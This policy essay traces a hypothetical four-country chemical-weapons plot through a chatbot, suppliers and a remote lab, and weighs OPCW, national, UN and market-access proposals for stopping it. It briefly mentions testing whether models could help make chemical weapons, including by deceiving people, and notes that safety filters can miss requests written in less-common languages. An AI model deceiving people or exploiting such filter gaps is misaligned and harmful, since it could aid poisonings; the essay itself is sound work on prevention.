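National laws that make AI companies and remote laboratories check their customers would probably do more to stop a cross-border plot than any of the international proposals. A small permanent AI team at the OPCW would be cheap and useful, but it wouldn't receive warnings about individuals. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework on AI risks. The framework could eventually spread common rules to countries that have none, but governments have not yet negotiated it.

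### A plot in four countries

Suppose a man in country B wants to make a toxic chemical. He asks a chatbot run by a company in country A for advice, buys ingredients from country C and pays a remote laboratory in country D to do part of the work. None of the ingredients is on a control list. These channels exist, though the dates in the table are hypothetical.

| Day and place | Who learns what | Available channel and its speed | Where the warning stops |
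|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, country A | A reviewer at the AI company reads the man's questions and closes his account | A call to the police, the same day if the company chooses | At the company, because he has named no target or date |
| Day 2, country A | A second AI company sees an ordinary new customer | The Frontier Model Forum, which has no deadline | Between the two companies, because their agreement doesn't clearly cover someone who only asked and got a refusal |
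| Day 9, country C | A supplier refuses an order that the man can't explain | A report to C's police, compulsory only in some countries and for some chemicals | At the supplier's sales desk |
| Day 12, country C | A second supplier accepts a similar order and ships it | An export licence, but only if the supplier knows or learns of a weapons purpose | At the border, because customs officers have no reason to open the parcel |
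| Day 20, country D | The remote laboratory sees a name, an affiliation and a set of instructions | The laboratory's own voluntary checks | At the laboratory, which has heard nothing from A or C |
| The following year, The Hague | The OPCW receives yearly figures from B, C and D | Declarations, which list transfers of scheduled chemicals only | In the national offices, which have nothing to declare |

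The warning is not passed on at six points, though no company or official has necessarily broken a rule. The first AI company closed the man's account, as many people would want, but only he learned of its suspicion.

If the company reports him, the outcome depends mainly on speed. Suppose the company calls the police in A within a day, and they take two more days to reach B's police through INTERPOL's network. Detectives could then visit the man on day 3, before he has ordered anything, and nobody in C or D would need to hear of him.

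If the company and officials respond as slowly as OpenAI and the Australian government did to the Medicare breach, the company will investigate for nearly four weeks before it writes to anyone, and officials will take another 12 days to ask their first questions. By then, about day 40, the parcel will probably have arrived and the laboratory may have finished its work.

Even a fast report can fail. A's police may not know which country to call because the man has hidden his location. B's police may have nobody who can judge whether the chatbot's answers were dangerous. If the man works for B's government, calling B's police would alert the plotters. In each case, only the suppliers and the laboratory could still stop him, and they don't know what the AI company knows.

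### Permanent AI work at the OPCW

The OPCW working group on AI wants the organisation to keep reviewing the technology, contact the makers of synthesis-planning tools and list signs of misuse. The group's mandate ended in December 2025, so permanent staff would have to do this work.

The Executive Council could probably order such work without changing the treaty, because it has done something similar for terrorism. In April 2010 it asked for information on the OPCW's contribution to anti-terrorism efforts, and it made a further request in 2017. The Director-General still sends it a note on the subject every year, according to OPCW (2026). A similar note on AI would at least give the OPCW a yearly deadline for this work.

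A coalition of non-governmental groups asked the member states' annual conference for long-term funding and a regular place for civil society in the OPCW's work on AI (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025, *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The coalition also wants the OPCW to use AI for real-time monitoring, so that it can spot the misuse of dual-use chemicals early. But the OPCW learns of most transfers only through yearly totals, and better software can't make those arrive sooner.

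In the four-country plot, an OPCW team would have helped mostly before day 0. It might have persuaded the laboratory in D to ask harder questions, or taught an officer in B to recognize a worrying request. Once the plot was under way, it could have done little unless B's police asked for advice.

Some governments may fear that overseeing AI would overload the OPCW or drag it into political fights. Both risks would be serious if the organisation started to receive reports about individuals. Most of the people named would be harmless, and the OPCW has no police officers to check them. Naming a suspect in Russia or the United States would also start the kind of quarrel that followed its findings on Syria. A team that only writes technical guidance would largely avoid both problems. The working group seems to have a modest role in mind, since it doesn't expect the OPCW to take part in every discussion.

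Funding could still cause political trouble. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its budget, so it may depend on donations for its work on AI. At a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng said that China was ready to help develop AI "public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons, according to People's Daily Online's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Free software could be a real help to a National Authority with two employees. But if one government supplied most of the tools, its rivals would want to inspect the code before allowing its use on declarations.

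Another objection, that a list of misuse signs would teach attackers what to avoid, applies only to a detailed list, which would need to stay secret. The general signs are already public. Draft American guidance from January 2025, which the working group cites, mentions odd patterns of access, irregular computing loads and the use of remote services for sensitive tasks.

Some signs also stay useful after an attacker has read about them. If the man in B learns that hidden connections attract attention, he may switch to an ordinary one, and then the company can see which country he is in.

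### Compulsory checks on customers and models

Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, set out rules for the United States alone. Their brief comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks. Its main proposals for chemistry are:

- **Tests of models.** Developers would have to find out before release whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a chemical weapon, including by deceiving people or arranging illegal payments.
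- **Checks on customers and orders.** AI developers would have to know who their customers are. Laboratories and synthesis companies would have to check both the buyer and the order.
- **Limits on downloads.** Developers could not freely publish the weights of a model that can discover dangerous toxins, or that someone could modify to do so.
- **Strict liability.** A developer would have to pay for harm that its system caused or made easier, even if it had taken reasonable care.

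The OPCW's working group suggests similar checks for synthesis-planning software, but only as voluntary good practice.

If A and D both had these rules, the AI company would know the man's real name on day 0, and the second company would know it when he tried to open another account. The laboratory would have to confirm his affiliation before it ran anything. He would have a better chance with a downloaded model, which is why the limits on publishing weights matter, though they can't recall a model that is already public.

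The brief doesn't require companies to report the suspicious customers they find, which is an important gap. The AI company in A could identify the man, refuse him and tell nobody. Banks, whose customer checks are the model for part of the proposal, usually have to refuse such customers and report them. But American financial firms file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, and investigators can't follow up most of them. A reporting duty for AI companies should therefore begin only after a trained person has reviewed the case.

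Chaudhry and Klein also want companies that sell synthesis services to make sure they are corresponding with a person. Their concern is reasonable, because an AI agent could write to dozens of suppliers in an afternoon. But honest firms also use software to buy chemicals, so a ban on automated enquiries would inconvenience many of them. Requiring a named person to take responsibility for each order would achieve much the same thing with less disruption.

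Strict liability would give developers a reason to prevent misuse that the law doesn't specifically mention, and they could not escape liability by showing that they had followed standard practice. But it might lead companies to refuse ordinary questions from toxicologists and pesticide chemists. In a case that involved several suppliers and a laboratory, a court would struggle to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the chatbot.

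Supporters of national measures argue that such laws would do more than anything governments could agree on at the OPCW or the UN. They are right about the AI company in A, because a government can demand a company's records and fine it for breaking the rules, and the OPCW can do neither. One parliament can also act faster than 193 governments can reach agreement.

However, A's laws don't bind the suppliers in C, and a plotter can look for a laboratory in whichever country has the weakest checks. National measures are also easy to undo. Chaudhry and Klein based part of their argument on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

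Kiyaei and Roul propose that CWC members develop international norms on how chemical industries may use AI. These norms wouldn't bind the laboratory in D until D's parliament turned them into law. They could still save a small country from writing its own rules from scratch, as the Australia Group's lists have done for export controls. The norms would need to cover chatbots and remote laboratories, as well as chemical manufacturers, to make much difference to the man in B, but the proposal is too general to show whether they would.

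### The UN Secretary-General's call

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Countries would also get help putting it into practice.

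Guterres wants member states to develop the framework within a year and has asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

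The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The comparison suits product safety better than deliberate misuse. Air-safety investigators publish what they learn from a crash so that other airlines can avoid the same fault, but a public report on a poisoning that nearly succeeded could help someone else carry one out.

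The request for openness about near misses is the most relevant part for the four-country plot. The laws in California and New York require a report only after great harm, so a rule on near misses could cover cases they don't. But a near miss usually means a failure that almost caused an accident, and on day 0 the AI company's safeguards worked. Negotiators would have to state that an attempted chemical plot counts. Guterres also wants the reports so that countries can learn from one another. A careful account written months later would serve that purpose, but it would come too late for B's police, who need a name and address within days.

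Common testing could help earlier. A UN-backed scientific panel finds that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If the man in B writes in one of these, the company's filter may miss his messages and the chatbot may be more willing to answer. Tests by people who speak the language would find this weakness before he did. The tests could also teach some of B's officials how to read a chatbot transcript.

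The summit's other ideas for poorer countries have less to do with chemical plots. For example, participants proposed regional pools of computer chips so that every country could have some computing power. These pools wouldn't help B's police act on a warning, though they may be a good way to spread the benefits of AI.

A year is very little time. The BWC's working group, set up in 2022, ended its August 2026 session with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Its staff sent out the seventh revision of the draft six days later. Voluntary principles are easier to agree on, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But that took about two years, and the text doesn't oblige anyone to report a dangerous customer. Guterres leaves office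 at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to keep governments negotiating.

The UN Secretary-General cannot impose a framework. The Security Council could, as it did with Resolution 1540, but the United States and China each have a veto, and together they host almost all the leading AI developers. The United States seems to prefer a lighter approach. At a meeting convened by President Trump in September, leading executives signed an agreement that relies mostly on companies policing themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

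### Conditions for selling AI abroad

Two leaders at the Bridgetown summit suggested ways for other countries to influence AI companies without waiting for the governments that host them. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, up from the six countries and ten companies reported at its launch two weeks earlier.

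Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants to require companies, as a condition of sale, to give her government a "kill switch" that could cut off their models in an emergency. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

A kill switch is much too broad a response to the man in B, because it would cut off every hospital and school that used the model, and he could still connect through another country. B could use the same bargaining power to demand something narrower, such as a report to its police within a day whenever a reviewer finds a credible chemical threat from a user in B. The company would know whom to call, and B would not need to wait for A's parliament to act.

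Macron's condition would help here only if the Paris Call's promise to share alerts about serious incidents covered unfinished plots.

Conditions of sale are more likely to work in a large market. An AI company would probably change its procedures to keep selling in the European Union, but it might leave a country as small as Barbados, so small states would have to make the same demand together. Conditions of sale also have no effect on models that people download for free.

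### How the proposals compare

The table judges each proposal by what it would do in a case like the four-country plot.

| Proposal | Legal authority | Access to data | Speed | Confidentiality | States that host AI companies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent AI work at the OPCW (its working group) | Enough for advice and outreach | None to chats or private orders | Guidance within months; no live warnings | Strong existing rules | Likely to accept it if it stays advisory | A few salaries, from a budget with a large hole in it |
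| Compulsory customer checks and model tests (Chaudhry and Klein) | Strong, but only inside one country | The best, because companies hold the names, chats and orders | Perhaps a year or two to pass; warnings within days if the law also requires reports | Depends on the companies and police; privacy groups would object | They would have to pass the laws themselves | Falls mainly on companies and their customers |
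| International norms for AI in the chemical industry (Kiyaei and Roul) | Weak until states turn them into law | None directly | Probably years | Little secret information involved | Could sign general norms without changing much | Low, mostly meetings |
| Global framework on AI risks (Guterres) | None until governments agree | Incident reports, if the definition covers plots | One-year target, probably longer | Hard, if many governments receive the reports | Essential, and far from certain | High if it pays for independent testing and aid |
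| Conditions for selling AI (Macron and Mottley) | Strong inside each buyer's market | Whatever companies agree to provide | Fast for a large market | The buyer's government could misuse users' names | Their consent isn't necessary, but they may retaliate | Low, unless the company leaves |

Customer checks and conditions of sale are more promising than the other proposals because they apply to the companies that hold the evidence. They could also support each other. If one country passes a good law, its companies will already have procedures that another country can ask to benefit from. If it refuses, pressure from large customers may still lead its companies to adopt some of the same procedures.

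The OPCW's contribution is smaller but faces fewer obstacles, so there is no reason to delay it until the larger questions are settled. The UN framework is the hardest to judge, because a strong text could reach all four countries at once but a weak one might do nothing for the man's case.

### Connecting the warnings

Even if governments adopted all five proposals, the AI company's flag in A and the supplier's refusal in C could remain in separate files.

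Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and human review leaves about nine plotters and 1,000 harmless people under suspicion. Suppose also that chemical suppliers have recently refused orders from half of the plotters and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless people. Comparing the company's list of suspects with the suppliers' list of refused customers would pick out four or five plotters and one harmless person. The refusal rate for harmless people may be too low, since many of them will be chemists who place odd orders. If it is 1 in 100, the comparison would pick out ten harmless people, and roughly three in ten matches would be plotters. That is still far better than the 1 in 110 from the company's review alone.

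INTERPOL's planned database of chemical incidents could hold the refusals if suppliers reported them to the police. The steering committee of INTERPOL's chemical-security congress could start working out the details. Representatives of police, the OPCW, the European Union and private industry attended the committee's October 2025 meeting, according to UNICRI. It would make sense to invite an AI company and a remote laboratory to the next one.

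Good data may be scarce. Geoffrey Otieno of the Chemical Society of Kenya also told the committee that Kenyan chemists receive training in ethics and safety but that security needs more attention. He asked for accurate inventories of the chemicals that private companies hold. A supplier in C that doesn't know what it has in stock is unlikely to notice a strange order or a theft.

Governments may also refuse to pass intelligence to rivals, because a shared warning can reveal how they learned of a plot. This is a strong objection to any system that depends on intelligence reports. States do share such warnings with allies, and one tip led German police to the ricin maker in Cologne, but the United States is unlikely to be as open with Russia.

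However, much of the evidence in the four-country plot consists of commercial records (a chatbot account, a refused order and a laboratory booking), and sharing them would not expose a spy. Software can also compare two sides' coded lists and reveal only the names on both. False names would defeat some of these comparisons, which is another reason to check customers' identities first.

None of this helps if A believes that B's government is behind the plot or would use the man's name to persecute him for something else. In that case, A could warn C and D without telling B. The supplier can refuse to ship the ingredients and the laboratory can refuse to run the experiment, and neither needs B's permission.
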